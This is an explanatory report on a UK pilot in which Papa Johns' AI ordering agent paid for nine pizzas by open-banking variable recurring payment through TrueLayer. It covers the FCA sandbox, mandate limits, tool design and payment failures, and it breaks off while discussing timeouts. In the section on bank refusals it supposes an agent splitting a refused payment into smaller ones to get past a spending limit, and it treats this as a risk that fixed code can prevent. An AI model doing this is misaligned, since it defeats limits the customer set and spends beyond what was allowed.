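# The UK trial in which an AI agent paid for Papa Johns pizzas from a bank account

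## The pizza order, the companies involved and the basic terms

On 27 November 2026 the payments company TrueLayer announced that an AI agent had taken a Papa Johns order in the UK for nine mini margherita pizzas and paid for it from the customer's bank account, without a debit or credit card. TrueLayer ran the pilot with banks including Lloyds and NatWest, in a test programme that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, offers to firms developing AI products. TrueLayer describes the result as the UK's first "agentic Pay by Bank" payment, meaning a bank transfer requested by an AI agent on a person's behalf.

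The fullest account of the order is Faisal (2026), *An AI Agent Just Bought Nine Pizzas With No Card*, published on a small technology news site. In this account, a group of people described the occasion and their dietary requirements to Papa Johns' ordering agent, which suggested flavours and quantities. They chose nine mini margheritas and confirmed the order, and the agent then requested payment to Papa Johns from a Lloyds account. Monitor's Slovenian report, *Umetna inteligenca je prvič sama naročila in plačala pico brez bančne kartice* (roughly, "AI orders and pays for a pizza by itself for the first time, without a bank card"), gives the same sequence. TrueLayer has published much less detail, saying that the agent helps the customer with the order and then pays from the linked account. The occasion, the dietary requirements and the number of pizzas come only from press reports.

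The AI agent belonged to Papa Johns, which also sold the pizzas. Neely (2026) argues in *The first agent payment was a pizza* that this is the detail to watch, because a seller's agent shapes the conversation and the options that the customer sees. TrueLayer, a London company founded in 2016 by Francesco Simoneschi and Luca Martinetti, connected Papa Johns to the banks. It says that its network has more than 30 million users in 22 countries and handles over $150 billion of payments a year. TrueLayer says the banks' job was to check each payment against limits that the customer had set. It is safe to infer that the customer's bank also sent the money, since every payment of this type works that way.

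The FCA had a smaller role. It chose TrueLayer for the programme, gave it computing resources and advice, and organised the event where TrueLayer presented its findings.

Most of the payment system was in place long before the agent. Papa Johns announced in April 2025 that customers across the UK could pay straight from their bank accounts, and the option had by then processed thousands of orders, according to *Pizza by Bank* (Russell, 2025), written by TrueLayer's director of communications. TrueLayer's place in the FCA programme became public on 22 July 2026, when the company already had a working prototype. *TrueLayer selected for FCA's Supercharged Sandbox to test agentic payments* (Russell, 2026) describes the prototype as a "human-in-the-loop" purchase inside an AI shopping agent, meaning that a person still took part in the transaction. It offered a single immediate payment or Bank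 on File, a product in which the customer sets up a recurring approval for later purchases. The Papa Johns pilot resembles Bank on File, since the customer links an account once and the agent can use it afterwards, though TrueLayer did not use that name when it announced the pilot. TrueLayer presented its findings at the FCA's showcase on 26 November and announced the pilot the next day, Black Friday.

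### The Supercharged Sandbox

The FCA calls its programme the Supercharged Sandbox. In software, a sandbox is a closed environment where experiments cannot damage anything outside it. According to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* page, participating firms get a secure cloud environment with graphics processors (the chips that run large AI models), commercial AI tools, expert advice and a chance to present their work at the end. They also get synthetic datasets, which imitate financial records so firms can experiment without using real customers' data. The technology company NayaOne provides the platform and the chipmaker NVIDIA provides computing. In July 2026 the FCA announced that the AI company Anthropic would give participants access to its model Claude to speed up their development work.

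TrueLayer belonged to the second group of firms, which has access from 13 July to 31 December 2026. The FCA chose 21 organisations from 199 applications for this group, and 22 from 132 for the first, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Russell wrote that the second group had a particular focus on agentic payments, but the FCA lists "safer agent-led payments and commerce" as only one of five areas of work. The others include fraud detection and access to financial services for vulnerable people.

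Papa Johns, NatWest and Lloyds Bank are not on the FCA's list of accepted firms, although Scottish Widows, the pensions business in the same group as Lloyds, is. The FCA's list includes only 19 of the 21 firms. *FCA Enlists Anthropic for Its Supercharged Sandbox*, a note from the law firm Charltons Quantum, lists all 21, and the pizza chain and the two banks are not among them either. TrueLayer therefore held the place in the sandbox, and the other companies joined the pilot as its partners.

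The FCA states that taking part in the sandbox "does not indicate FCA approval, endorsement, or authorisation of a product or service". Charltons Quantum adds that the programme waives no rules, so a firm that needs a licence to offer its product to the public still needs one when the programme ends. TrueLayer already had a licence, because the FCA authorises it under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, the UK's main law on payment firms. Presumably that authorisation, rather than the sandbox, gave TrueLayer the right to start a payment from a customer's account. The company behind an AI agent may also need its own licence. Two days before TrueLayer's announcement, Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reported new FCA guidance under which firms whose agents start transactions must work out which of their activities require authorisation.

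Faisal reports that, according to TrueLayer, the pizzas went to a real customer, which is odd for a purchase made in the Supercharged Sandbox. Charltons Quantum states that this sandbox involves no live market activity and distinguishes it from the FCA's older and better-known regulatory sandbox, in which firms try products on real consumers under the regulator's controls. The FCA's selection criteria also treat live-market testing as something that may follow the programme. In 2025 the FCA proposed another scheme, AI Live Testing, for firms that are ready to use their AI.

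TrueLayer most likely did development work in the sandbox and made the payment outside it, over its ordinary connections to the banks. None of the resources that the FCA lists could take money out of a bank account. TrueLayer states only that it conducted the pilot "through" the sandbox, which is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it. Pizza Marketplace's *Papa Johns U.K. completes AI ordering, direct pay pilot* (2026) makes this less clear by placing the pilot in the FCA's "regulatory sandbox", which would imply that the regulator had overseen a live trial on consumers.

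### The terms, with the pizza order as the example

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions, such as placing an order, as well as answering questions. The law firm Pinsent Masons defines AI agents as systems that act with little or no human input. Papa Johns' agent had a fair amount of human input, since people told it what they wanted and confirmed the order. But it went beyond a chatbot by requesting the payment.

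It was also a merchant's agent, which means that the seller runs it. A buyer's agent acts for the customer, and could in principle have compared Papa Johns with other pizzerias. The publicity makes this difference easy to miss, because Simoneschi, TrueLayer's chief executive, introduced the pilot with a remark about how "personal agents" are changing shopping, although the pilot did not test one.

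Open banking is the UK system that lets licensed firms read a customer's account data or start payments from the account, with the customer's consent. The firms' software sends requests to the banks through connections that the banks provide, known as APIs (application programming interfaces). In the pizza order, open banking allowed a request that began in Papa Johns' ordering software to reach the customer's bank, and the agent never needed the customer's banking password.

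Pay by Bank uses open banking to pay a merchant by direct transfer. In 2025, Papa Johns customers who chose it at the online checkout approved the purchase with their bank, often by fingerprint or face scan in the banking app. The money then went to Papa Johns without passing through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The payment for the nine pizzas worked the same way, except that an agent made the request.

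TrueLayer was the pilot's payment initiation provider, a licensed firm that asks the customer's bank to make a payment. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, says the core function of such a provider is to start payments directly from the customer's account with the customer's explicit consent. Headlines in which the AI agent "paid" for the pizzas simplify a process with several steps. If the pilot followed the normal pattern for such payments, the agent requested the payment, TrueLayer passed the request to the bank, and the bank decided whether to pay.

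A variable recurring payment (VRP) is one of a series of open banking payments that can vary in amount under a single approval. A standing order, by contrast, sends the same sum every time. With VRPs, a customer could buy nine mini pizzas this week and two large ones next month without going back to the bank for a new approval. The pizza payment was a commercial VRP because the money went to a business rather than to another of the customer's own accounts.

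A mandate is the customer's approval for a series of payments. It names the payee, here Papa Johns, and limits what the agent can spend. TrueLayer says the customer sets it up once and can cancel it at any time, with the merchant or in the banking app.

### Where the accounts differ, and what is unpublished

The published accounts differ on which banks were involved. TrueLayer describes them as "including Lloyds and Natwest", which leaves room for others. Neely mentions only Lloyds. Faisal says the money came from a Lloyds account and that Lloyds, TrueLayer and Papa Johns ran the trial together, but repeats TrueLayer's statement that the pilot was the first use of both Lloyds' and NatWest's VRP connections for agentic payments. Dina (2026), in *Papa John’s AI agent pays from a bank account*, names both banks but does not say which held the customer's account.

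These versions are consistent if the nine pizzas were paid for from a Lloyds account and TrueLayer used NatWest's connection for something else, perhaps a second order or a technical test, but this is a guess. The number of payments in the pilot is unpublished. TrueLayer refers to "a Pay by Bank payment", in the singular. But each payment comes from one account, so if the agent did pay through both banks' connections, it must have made at least two payments.

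The sources contradict each other more plainly on approval. Faisal writes that the customer approves each payment in the banking app, whereas TrueLayer says that the customer sets up the mandate once and the bank then checks every payment against it. TrueLayer's version is more credible, because the company ran the pilot and because there would be no point in using VRPs if the customer had to approve every purchase. TrueLayer also says that "authorisation happens within the user's bank app", which seems to refer to linking the account, though a reader could easily take it to mean approving every payment.

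The figure of nine pizzas is less well supported than it looks from the number of outlets that carry it, though no report contradicts it. TrueLayer's announcement does not include it. Dina credits the Guardian, and Pizza Marketplace took its account from another trade publication, Hospitality Technology, so several of the reports may go back to a single original.

Neither the price nor the date of the order has been published. Without the price, it is impossible to tell how close the agent came to the customer's spending limit. If the whole pilot took place while TrueLayer was in the sandbox, the order was placed between 13 July and the presentation on 26 November. Most of the coverage uses 27 November, which is the date of the announcement.

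Neither company has named the AI model behind the agent. It could be Claude, which TrueLayer had access to through the FCA's programme, but the FCA offered Claude as a development tool, and the agent belonged to Papa Johns. A Google model might be a better guess, because the assistant in Papa Johns' app, Lou AI, runs on Google Cloud's Food Ordering agent, as Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Papa Johns lays claim to industry first with launch of Lou AI* reported in April 2026. That ordering agent is part of Google's Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience, according to Food On Demand's *Papa Johns First to Deploy Google Cloud AI Ordering Agent*. However, no published source connects Lou AI with the UK pilot, and Papa Johns or TrueLayer may have built a separate agent for it. Until one of them names the model, test results for Claude or Gemini don't show how reliably this agent takes an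 order.

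## Linking the bank account and setting the limits

Before Papa Johns' agent could request any money, the customer had to link a bank account to their Papa Johns account and approve a mandate. TrueLayer has published only an outline of this set-up, without the pilot's limits. This section therefore takes its details from the UK open banking standard, the common technical rules for banks' connections, which Open Banking Limited maintains and publishes under the name Open Banking UK. The pilot's set-up probably followed the standard closely, because it used Lloyds' and NatWest's VRP connections.

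### The set-up in order

Open Banking UK's *Variable Recurring Payments API Profile* gives the sequence. With the pilot's companies filled in, it would run like this:

1. The customer chooses their bank on a screen connected to TrueLayer, and agrees to the payee and the limits. They can name the account now or pick it later, once they reach the bank.
2. TrueLayer sends the bank a copy of the proposed mandate. The bank gives it an identification number and marks it as awaiting authorisation. No payment is possible yet, because the bank has only TrueLayer's word that the customer agreed.
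3. A link takes the customer to the bank's app. If they are ordering on a laptop, the bank can send a prompt to their phone instead.
4. The bank checks who the customer is and shows them the mandate as TrueLayer registered it. The customer picks an account if they haven't already done so, then accepts or rejects the mandate as a whole.
5. The bank marks the mandate as authorised and returns the customer to where they started, with a code that TrueLayer exchanges for an access token. The token is a digital key that lets TrueLayer request payments under this mandate.

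The identity check in step 4 is strong customer authentication, which requires two independent factors of different types. A factor can be something the customer knows (a passcode), has (a phone registered with the bank) or is (a fingerprint). A customer who opens the banking app with a fingerprint on their registered phone can supply two factors at once.

Normally the customer authenticates only once. Each mandate states how the customer will authenticate later payments, and it can state that they won't need to, so a payment can go through while they are doing something else. In that case, the payee is fixed, and the bank treats it as one the customer trusts. According to Open Banking UK's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs*, a customer who later removes the payee from the bank's list of trusted payees has to authenticate again before any more payments can go out. The bank can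 also ask for a new check if it suspects fraud.

Under the other permitted method, the payment initiation provider carries out strong customer authentication itself, if the bank has agreed to this in a contract. The mandate can then leave the payee unspecified until each payment, which could suit agents that shop with many merchants. TrueLayer describes the pilot as having one set-up and an account linked to Papa Johns, which fits a fixed payee much better.

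### What each party holds afterwards

The bank holds the approved mandate and must count the payments made under it. TrueLayer holds the mandate's ID number and the access token, which lasts as long as the mandate does. To use the token, TrueLayer and the bank must prove their identities to each other when they connect, so a thief who copied only the token should not be able to spend with it.

The standard covers only the customer, the provider and the bank, so what Papa Johns and its agent held can only be inferred. Papa Johns most likely stored a reference that TrueLayer could use to identify the customer's mandate. The agent needed only a way to tell Papa Johns' ordering software to take payment. The software could then add the reference without the language model seeing it. Neither Papa Johns nor TrueLayer has confirmed this design.

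TrueLayer says that the agent never receives any passwords or credentials. This is plausible because the customer proves their identity directly to the bank, which then gives TrueLayer a token that works only for this mandate. The password never passes through Papa Johns' systems, so nobody can trick the agent into revealing it.

However, the agent doesn't need a password to spend money. Once the mandate is in place, the agent can use it for a mistaken request as easily as for a correct one, so the customer depends on the mandate's terms for protection.

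### The fields of a mandate

Open Banking UK's *Domestic VRP consents* defines the fields that a mandate can contain. These are the main ones:

| Field | What it sets | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The name and number of the account that receives the money | Yes, unless a contract between bank and provider lets the provider name it later |
| Maximum per payment | The largest single payment | Yes |
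| Maximum per period | The most that all payments together can reach in a day, week, fortnight, month, half-year or year | At least one, and up to six |
| How the period is counted | Whether a month, for example, runs from the date of set-up or follows the calendar | Yes, for each period limit |
| Start date | When the mandate takes effect | No; without one, it starts on approval |
| End date | When the mandate expires | No; without one, it has no expiry |

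For commercial VRPs, a contract can also let the provider leave out the limits at set-up and supply them with each payment. That would remove much of the protection, but TrueLayer says customers set limits when they link the account. Modulr, another payments company, requires a maximum per payment and at least one period limit, according to its *Creating a cVRP Consent*.

The first allowance depends on whether the limit's period follows the calendar or runs from the set-up date. If a calendar period has already begun, the bank reduces the first allowance in proportion to the days left. In Open Banking UK's example, a customer who sets a limit of £300 per calendar month on 6 June can spend £250 in June, because 25 of its 30 days remain. If the month runs from the set-up date, the full £300 is available immediately.

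None of these fields describes the goods, so a mandate for Papa Johns would cover anything the company sells, in any quantity, as long as the total stays within the limits. There is also no standard limit on the number of payments. The provider can send the bank context to help it assess risk, such as the type of merchant and the delivery address, but this is optional.

The mandate also has no standard field for the agent. It gives permission to TrueLayer, and any software that can send a request through TrueLayer could use that permission. In *Payment choice, not cards by default*, Coulson (2026) lists a related gap, which is that the data sent with each payment cannot yet show that an AI agent generated the payment. Coulson, TrueLayer's UK public policy lead, wrote this in July, four months before the company announced the pilot.

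### Who sets the limits, and who enforces them

Open Banking UK requires the provider either to let customers enter their own limits or to fill in suggested limits that customers can change. The provider must also make sure that the limits are "sufficiently narrow" for the service, so a suggested limit of £1,000 a month would be hard to justify for pizza orders.

The customer first agrees to the limits with the provider, then approves them at the bank. They cannot edit the figures there, so a customer who decides in the banking app that £100 a month is too much has to reject the mandate and start again. TrueLayer says in its announcement that the customer sets the limit "with their bank", which leaves out the first step. The figures that Papa Johns or TrueLayer suggest may matter a good deal, since many people will probably accept them unchanged.

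TrueLayer must not submit a payment that exceeds the limits, and the bank must not carry one out. The bank's check is more valuable because it doesn't depend on Papa Johns' software, the agent or TrueLayer working correctly. Coulson stresses that the bank rejects an excessive payment before any money moves. The bank can also refuse a payment that is within the mandate but above its own limit for online payments.

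Nobody, including the agent and TrueLayer, can raise the limits of an existing mandate. Open Banking UK allows changes only to convert a mandate to a newer version of the standard, and the bank must reject any conversion that alters the amounts or dates. To raise a limit from £100 a month to £150, the customer would have to approve a new mandate at the bank.

This supports TrueLayer's statement that no AI agent can exceed the spending limit, but the bank applies the limit to each mandate separately, and a customer can approve several mandates for the same payee. Someone who links the same account twice, with a limit of £100 a month each time, has allowed up to £200 a month.

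### Cancelling a mandate

The standard describes cancelling with the provider, but TrueLayer's announcement refers to cancelling with the merchant. A customer who cancels with Papa Johns therefore presumably relies on Papa Johns to tell TrueLayer. TrueLayer must then stop requesting payments and tell the bank, which deletes the mandate. A customer who changes their mind has to set up a new mandate.

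Cancelling in the banking app is more direct. The bank then refuses all further requests and makes a notice of the cancellation available to TrueLayer. The customer can later restore the same mandate, with the same limits, by authenticating again. The banking app looks like the safer choice for someone worried about what an agent is doing, because cancelling there works even if the merchant or provider is slow to act.

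Neither method reliably stops a payment that is already under way. Open Banking UK says that the payment may still go through after a cancellation, depending on the bank, and that the standard has no way to withdraw a single payment once the provider has started it.

Forgotten mandates are another weakness. A mandate with no end date stays active however long it goes unused, and the bank should not cut off the provider's access just because of inactivity. Open Banking UK leaves providers to manage dormant mandates. A customer who links an account for one office party could still have a working mandate years later, so an end date would be a sensible default for occasional purchases like pizza.

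### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. A mini margherita costs £3.50, so nine cost £31.50. The customer has set a maximum of £40 per payment and £100 per calendar month, and the mandate has been running for some time.

Three orders of nine pizzas each in the same month come to £94.50, and the bank allows them all. A fourth would bring the total to £126, so the bank refuses it. The refused payment doesn't count towards the limit, so the customer still has £5.50 to spend that month, enough for one more mini pizza.

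If the agent mistakenly orders eleven pizzas instead of nine, the payment is £38.50 and the bank allows it. Twelve would cost £42, which is over the limit, so the bank would refuse the payment even if the customer really wanted twelve.

Open Banking UK states that refunds do not restore the mandate's allowance, so the £38.50 would still count even if the customer got a full refund for the eleven pizzas. The customer could place one correct order that month, bringing the total to £70, but a second would bring it to £101.50 and fail.

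The monthly limit also allows £200 to leave the account within two days. The agent could spend £100 on 31 January, in payments of £40, £40 and £20, and another £100 on 1 February, when a new month begins. Counting months from the set-up date would only move the problem to another day of the month.

At most £1,200 can leave the account in a calendar year. A 365-day period can include parts of 13 calendar months, for example from 31 January to 30 January of the next year, so the maximum for such a period is £1,300.

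A mandate set up late in the month can start with too small an allowance. If the customer had set this one up on 27 November, with four of the month's 30 days left, the November allowance would have been £13.33 and the bank would have refused the first order of nine pizzas. A company that wants customers to link an account and order straight away would do better to count the month from the date of set-up.

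Tighter limits reduce the possible loss but also block some orders the customer wants. The table compares four settings at the same illustrative price, again assuming that the mandate is already running and that periods follow the calendar.

| Limits | Nine-pizza orders allowed per month | Largest order allowed | Most that can leave in two days | Most that can leave in a calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
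| £40 per payment, £100 per month | 3 | 11 pizzas | £200 | £1,200 |
| £32 per payment, £100 per month | 3 | 9 pizzas | £200 | £1,200 |
| £40 per payment, £40 per month | 1 | 11 pizzas | £80 | £480 |
| £40 per payment, £40 per week, £100 per month | 3, in different weeks | 11 pizzas | £80 | £1,200 |

Lowering the maximum per payment to £32 stops the mistaken order of eleven, but a £1 delivery charge would then block a correct order of nine. The lower maximum also does not prevent repeated payments. Cutting the monthly limit to £40 reduces the possible loss over both two days and a year, but allows only one party a month.

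The weekly limit looks like the best trade-off for most people. It cuts the most that can leave the account in two days from £200 to £80, and only prevents the customer from placing two such orders in one week. It does not reduce the possible loss over a year, but a customer who checks their bank statements should notice unwanted pizza payments long before then.

### Why shopping needs a commercial VRP

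The same technical standard covers transfers between a customer's own accounts, which the industry calls sweeping. A customer might use sweeping to move spare cash into savings each month, or to pay off a loan offered as an alternative to an overdraft. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, requires nine banks to let providers make these transfers.

The CMA's order does not cover sweeping to make online purchases. Open Banking UK considers even a transfer into a buy-now-pay-later account unlikely to qualify, because it is tied to a purchase. For commercial VRPs, providers need contracts with the banks, and the banks can add their own restrictions, which they cannot do with sweeping.

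The CMA therefore did not require Lloyds or NatWest to accept the pilot's payments. TrueLayer presumably had an agreement with each bank, though it has not published the terms. Papa Johns' existing Pay by Bank option does not have this problem because the customer approves each purchase separately.

Banks have a commercial reason to agree. Regulation required them to build the connections for VRPs, and Payment Expert (2026), a trade news site, reports that these have largely been a cost so far. Commercial VRPs give banks a chance to earn money from them. But a provider that had to negotiate separately with every bank would take a long time to cover most UK customers.

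### The UK Payments Initiative

The UK Payments Initiative (UKPI), an industry-owned company, aims to solve this problem with one rulebook for all its members. The rulebook covers how banks and providers handle payments, who communicates with customers and merchants, what participants charge and who is liable when something goes wrong. UKPI's 25 shareholders are the UK's nine largest banks and 16 payment initiation providers, according to its managing director, Richard Koch, in *Building the next chapter of UK payments* (2026).

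The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2025) reported that 31 firms had joined to establish UKPI, and it expected the first live payments in the first quarter of 2026. The public launch came on 2 June 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). *UK Payments Initiative Launches*, a note from the British Retail Consortium, repeats the claim that this is the UK's first new payment scheme since 2008.

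TrueLayer, which argues that the rollout should go faster, has a direct interest in the scheme's success because it expects to sell the resulting product. Its chief operating officer, Rob Kerrigan, won a seat on UKPI's board, according to *TrueLayer welcomes FCA launch of UK Payments Initiative* (Russell, 2025).

UKPI began with payments that it considered relatively simple, which Koch lists as regulated financial services, utilities, rail journeys, government payments and charity donations. Most of these involve an organisation that the customer already deals with regularly, and customers have less to dispute about an electricity bill than about a food delivery. Payment Expert reported in May that TrueLayer was already processing VRPs in financial services before the launch.

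### Where online shopping stands

Online shopping belongs to the second wave. When the scheme launched, Koch said that UKPI would develop from its first uses towards subscriptions and wider online commerce, according to Scottish Financial News' *Major banks line up behind recurring payments alternative to Visa and Mastercard*. Well before the launch, in January 2026, the banking trade body UK Finance, with the consultancy Deloitte, had proposed a fee structure for the second wave and several options for protecting purchases, as Duncan (2026) reported in *UK Finance proposes commercial model for ‘Wave 2’ cVRP*.

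Progress has since been slower than TrueLayer would like. In May, Payment Expert did not expect the second wave before late 2026. In July, Coulson wrote that Bank on File for online shopping was not yet live in the UK. Coulson urged UKPI to speed up, warning that people might start shopping through AI agents before Bank on File was ready.

Koch wrote that, as of 10 September, UKPI was still discussing with merchants, regulators and the scheme's members how to protect purchases, settle disputes and set prices. Retail adds risks that the first uses largely avoid, including disputes over goods, failed deliveries and merchants that go bankrupt. UKPI wants to rely as far as possible on the protections that merchants and online marketplaces already offer. Koch gave no date for opening the scheme to shops.

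Open Banking Expo's *Open Banking payments face reliability and data barriers, industry warns* (2026) covers an October discussion between Barclays, HSBC, the financial technology company Plaid and Open Banking Limited on what was still holding back Pay by Bank in general. On 27 November, TrueLayer said that the Papa Johns pilot would inform "the work to create the right conditions and standards" for using the technology at scale, but did not say that online shopping had gone live.

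Most likely, then, UKPI's scheme was not yet open to ordinary online shops when the agent bought the pizzas, and the pilot ran under separate arrangements with the banks. Other VRP schemes may also make such purchases possible. The PSR reported in December 2025 that other companies were developing their own, and the FCA's *Open banking takes next step forward with launch of UK Payments Initiative* welcomes competition between schemes. The FCA also plans to consult on long-term rules for open banking by the end of 2026, if Parliament gives it the necessary powers.

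## Taking the order and making the payment

Once the account was linked and the limits were set, the customers could order by talking to Papa Johns' agent. Simoneschi, TrueLayer's chief executive, gives the most direct account of the conversation. He said that "we" told the agent about the occasion and the dietary needs, and that it suggested flavours and quantities, according to bdnews24.com's Bengali report *যুক্তরাজ্যে কার্ড ছাড়াই পিৎজা অর্ডার করল এআই* (2026) (roughly, "AI orders pizza in the UK without a card"), which draws on the Independent. This matches Faisal's account.

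The "we" suggests that some of the customers were people from TrueLayer. According to Daily The Patriot's *In the UK, AI ordered pizza for the first time* (2026), the agent requested the money from "the team's bank account". TrueLayer has not identified the team, but if the team worked on the pilot, its members knew what the agent could do and wanted the order to succeed. Both reports also say the agent had access to the account, which overstates what it could do. A mandate lets TrueLayer request payments, but reading the account's transactions would need a separate permission.

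The accounts differ slightly on who chose the pizzas. Monitor reports that the agent proposed the nine small pizzas and the customers agreed, whereas Faisal says the group decided after hearing suggestions. The dietary requirements may explain why all nine were margheritas even though the agent recommends flavours. A margherita contains no meat, though an ordinary one does contain milk and gluten. Without a transcript, it is hard to tell how much the agent contributed.

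### How a language model places an order

Papa Johns has not described the agent's software, so this paragraph describes the usual design for such agents. A language model produces text and cannot add anything to a basket by itself. Developers give it a list of tools, which are functions in the shop's software, with a description of each one and the information it requires. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and the necessary values. Ordinary software checks whether the request is valid, carries it out if so, and sends the result back to the model.

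For the nine pizzas, the sequence would run roughly like this:

1. The customers describe the occasion and what people can eat. The model requests a menu search, perhaps for vegetarian items, and the shop's software returns the matches.
2. The model suggests flavours and quantities, and the customers choose.
3. The model fills in a request to change the basket, with the product code for a mini margherita and the quantity nine.
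4. The shop's software checks that the branch sells the item, looks up the price, applies any discount or delivery charge, and returns the total.
5. The customers see the basket and the total, and confirm.
6. The model requests payment for the basket, and the shop's software contacts TrueLayer.

The last step doesn't need the model, since a "confirm" button could start the payment directly. Reporters might still write that the agent had requested it. TrueLayer says only that the agent helps with the order and then pays, which would fit either the model or a button starting the payment.

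### Which steps to leave to the model

The shop's database already holds the right price, so letting the model supply it adds a risk for no benefit, even though a current model would very rarely get nine times £3.50 wrong. The same reasoning applies to most steps that involve money. The model is most useful where customers can phrase a request in many ways and several answers would be acceptable.

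| Decision | Who should make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What the customers are asking for | Model | Fixed code copes badly with requests like "something for a leaving party, two of us don't eat meat" |
| Which pizzas to suggest | Model | There is no single right answer, and the customers can say no |
| Which allergens a pizza contains | Fixed code, using the shop's records | A wrong answer could make someone ill |
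| The price and the total | Fixed code | There is one right answer, and the shop already has it |
| The payee and the mandate | Fixed code | Neither should change during an order, and a model that cannot choose the payee cannot send the money elsewhere |
| Whether the customers have confirmed | Fixed code, such as a button | A model could take "yes, but make two of them vegan" as approval of the old basket |
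| Whether the order is already paid | Fixed code, using the payment record | The conversation may be out of date or ambiguous |

The safest payment tool would accept only the basket's ID number from the model. Fixed code would then look up the total, the customer's mandate and the record of the confirmation. If someone added a tenth pizza after confirming, the basket would no longer match that record, and the software would require a new confirmation before paying.

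This design makes the agent less flexible. For example, it could not agree a special discount for a large order unless the developers had built a tool for that. This seems a small loss for pizza, and a shop that wants its agent to offer discounts can still set the permitted range in code.

### The life of a single payment

Once the customers have confirmed, the rest of the process looks much like any other VRP. TrueLayer's developer guide *Create a payment on a mandate* contains a sample request for £125, with a reference that appears to be for a March utility bill. The table shows what the main parts of the request might have contained for the pizzas, at the illustrative price of £3.50 each.

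| Part of the request | TrueLayer's sample | The pizza order |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate ID | A long code | The code for this customer's Papa Johns mandate |
| Amount in pence | 12500 | 3150 |
| Currency | GBP | GBP |
| Reference | UTIL-MAR-2026 | Probably an order number |
| Customer's involvement | "not_present" | Presumably present, since the customers had just confirmed |
| Idempotency key, a code that prevents double payment | A unique code | One code for this order |

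The request contains no payee, because the mandate already fixes it. It also has no list of goods, so the bank cannot check whether £31.50 is the right price for what the customers ordered.

Papa Johns' server needs its own access token to send this request. TrueLayer's *Create a payment mandate* explains that a merchant obtains the token with a client ID and a secret. This token gives the merchant access to TrueLayer, which uses a separate token to reach the customer's bank. The merchant also signs requests so TrueLayer can verify who sent them and that nobody has altered them. The secret and the signing key belong on the server, where the model cannot read them.

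TrueLayer then checks the payment against the mandate's limits and dates. If it passes, the payment goes ahead immediately without further authorisation from the customer, according to TrueLayer's guide. Acquired's *Recurring Pay by Bank (VRP)* describes a similar process, in which the customer sets up the payments once and they then repeat without the customer's involvement. Yapily, another payments company, also has customers authorise once, though it offers commercial VRPs only as a private test version. These accounts are further evidence against Faisal's statement that the customer approves each payment in the banking app.

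Next, TrueLayer sends the bank a payment request in the open banking standard's format. The bank checks that the mandate is still active, that the amount is within both the limit for one payment and the remaining allowance for the period, and that the account has enough money. It also runs its usual fraud checks. bdnews24.com reports that, according to TrueLayer, the pilot had limits for each transaction and each month.

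If the bank accepts the payment, it normally sends the money over Faster Payments, a UK system for transfers between bank accounts. Most of these transfers arrive within seconds, at any time of day, though some take up to two hours. TrueLayer has not named the system that carried the pizza payment, but Faster Payments is by far the most likely.

TrueLayer's *Create a mandate* lists two kinds of account that can receive the money, merchant accounts and external accounts. TrueLayer manages a merchant account on the shop's behalf, so it can see the money arrive. An external account would usually be the shop's own bank account, and TrueLayer may have to rely on what the customer's bank reports. The kind of account Papa Johns used has not been published.

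Finally, the shop has to learn that the payment succeeded. TrueLayer's *Bank on file integration checklist* recommends webhooks, which are automatic messages from TrueLayer to the merchant's server. The server should verify the signature on each message, because otherwise someone could forge a notice of payment and get pizzas without paying. Once the server has verified the confirmation, it can release the order to the branch, and the agent can tell the customers that their food is on its way.

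Papa Johns could also keep a record of the agent's part in the order. An older version of TrueLayer's *Create a payment on a mandate* describes an optional field for custom data, which TrueLayer saves and returns when the merchant looks up the payment. A conversation number in that field would help Papa Johns trace a disputed order. But the number might not reach the bank, so it would not close the gap Coulson identified in the data sent with payments.

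The pilot must have differed from TrueLayer's documented product in at least one way, because the documented settings for the first wave of Bank on File do not cover takeaway food. TrueLayer may have used a setting for later waves.

### Paying at delivery instead

According to the reports, the payment came straight after the confirmation, but a VRP would also let Papa Johns take it later. TrueLayer's *Variable Recurring Payments and sweeping* recommends VRPs for groceries and meal delivery because the amount can change until delivery. If the branch ran out of mini margheritas after making seven, Papa Johns could charge £24.50 for those seven without having to arrange a refund.

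Waiting to take payment shifts some risk to the shop, since the bank might refuse it when the food is already in the oven. It also makes the customers' confirmation less meaningful if the total can rise afterwards. A sensible rule would let the software charge less than the confirmed total without asking, but never more. For a cheap order that takes half an hour, paying at confirmation is simpler and probably better.

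### When the bank refuses

A refused payment is the easiest failure to handle, because no money has moved. The bank may refuse because the payment exceeds a limit, the customer has cancelled the mandate, the account doesn't have enough money or the payment looks fraudulent. Under the open banking standard, a bank that refuses a payment for exceeding a limit must say which limit. If TrueLayer passes this on, the agent can explain the problem and offer a smaller order or another way to pay. Meanwhile, Papa Johns' software should not send the order to the kitchen.

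The agent should not be able to work around the refusal. Suppose the limit is £40 per payment and £100 per month, as in the earlier example, and the customers want twelve pizzas for £42. The bank would refuse one payment of £42 but allow two of £21. An agent trying to complete the order might well split the payment this way, which would defeat the purpose of the limit. Fixed code can prevent this by allowing only one successful payment per order, for the full total.

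Customers may also be more likely to run short of money when they pay under a mandate. Eamon Lindsell, a senior product manager at Papa Johns, told Russell in 2025 that customers can see their balance at the company's existing Pay by Bank checkout. Someone who orders through the agent doesn't open the banking app and may not realise the account is nearly empty. The open banking standard reduces this risk by letting TrueLayer ask the bank in advance whether the money is available. The bank answers yes or no, without revealing the balance.

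Some requests fail before they reach the bank. Yapily's *Create VRP Payment* gives sample errors for a missing credential and for a request with invalid syntax. Resending the same request would not help in either case, so the agent should offer another payment method while the shop's developers fix the fault.

### Timeouts and repeated requests

A timeout is harder to deal with than a refusal because the shop can't tell whether the bank has paid. The shop's software has sent the request and received no answer in the time it allows. The request may have been lost on the way to the bank, or the bank may have sent the money and only the reply was lost.

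Spending limits are poor protection against double payment. If the software assumes that the payment failed and sends a new one, the customers could pay £63 for a £31.50 order. The bank would allow this, and even a third payment, because each payment is below £40 and the total would still be below £100.

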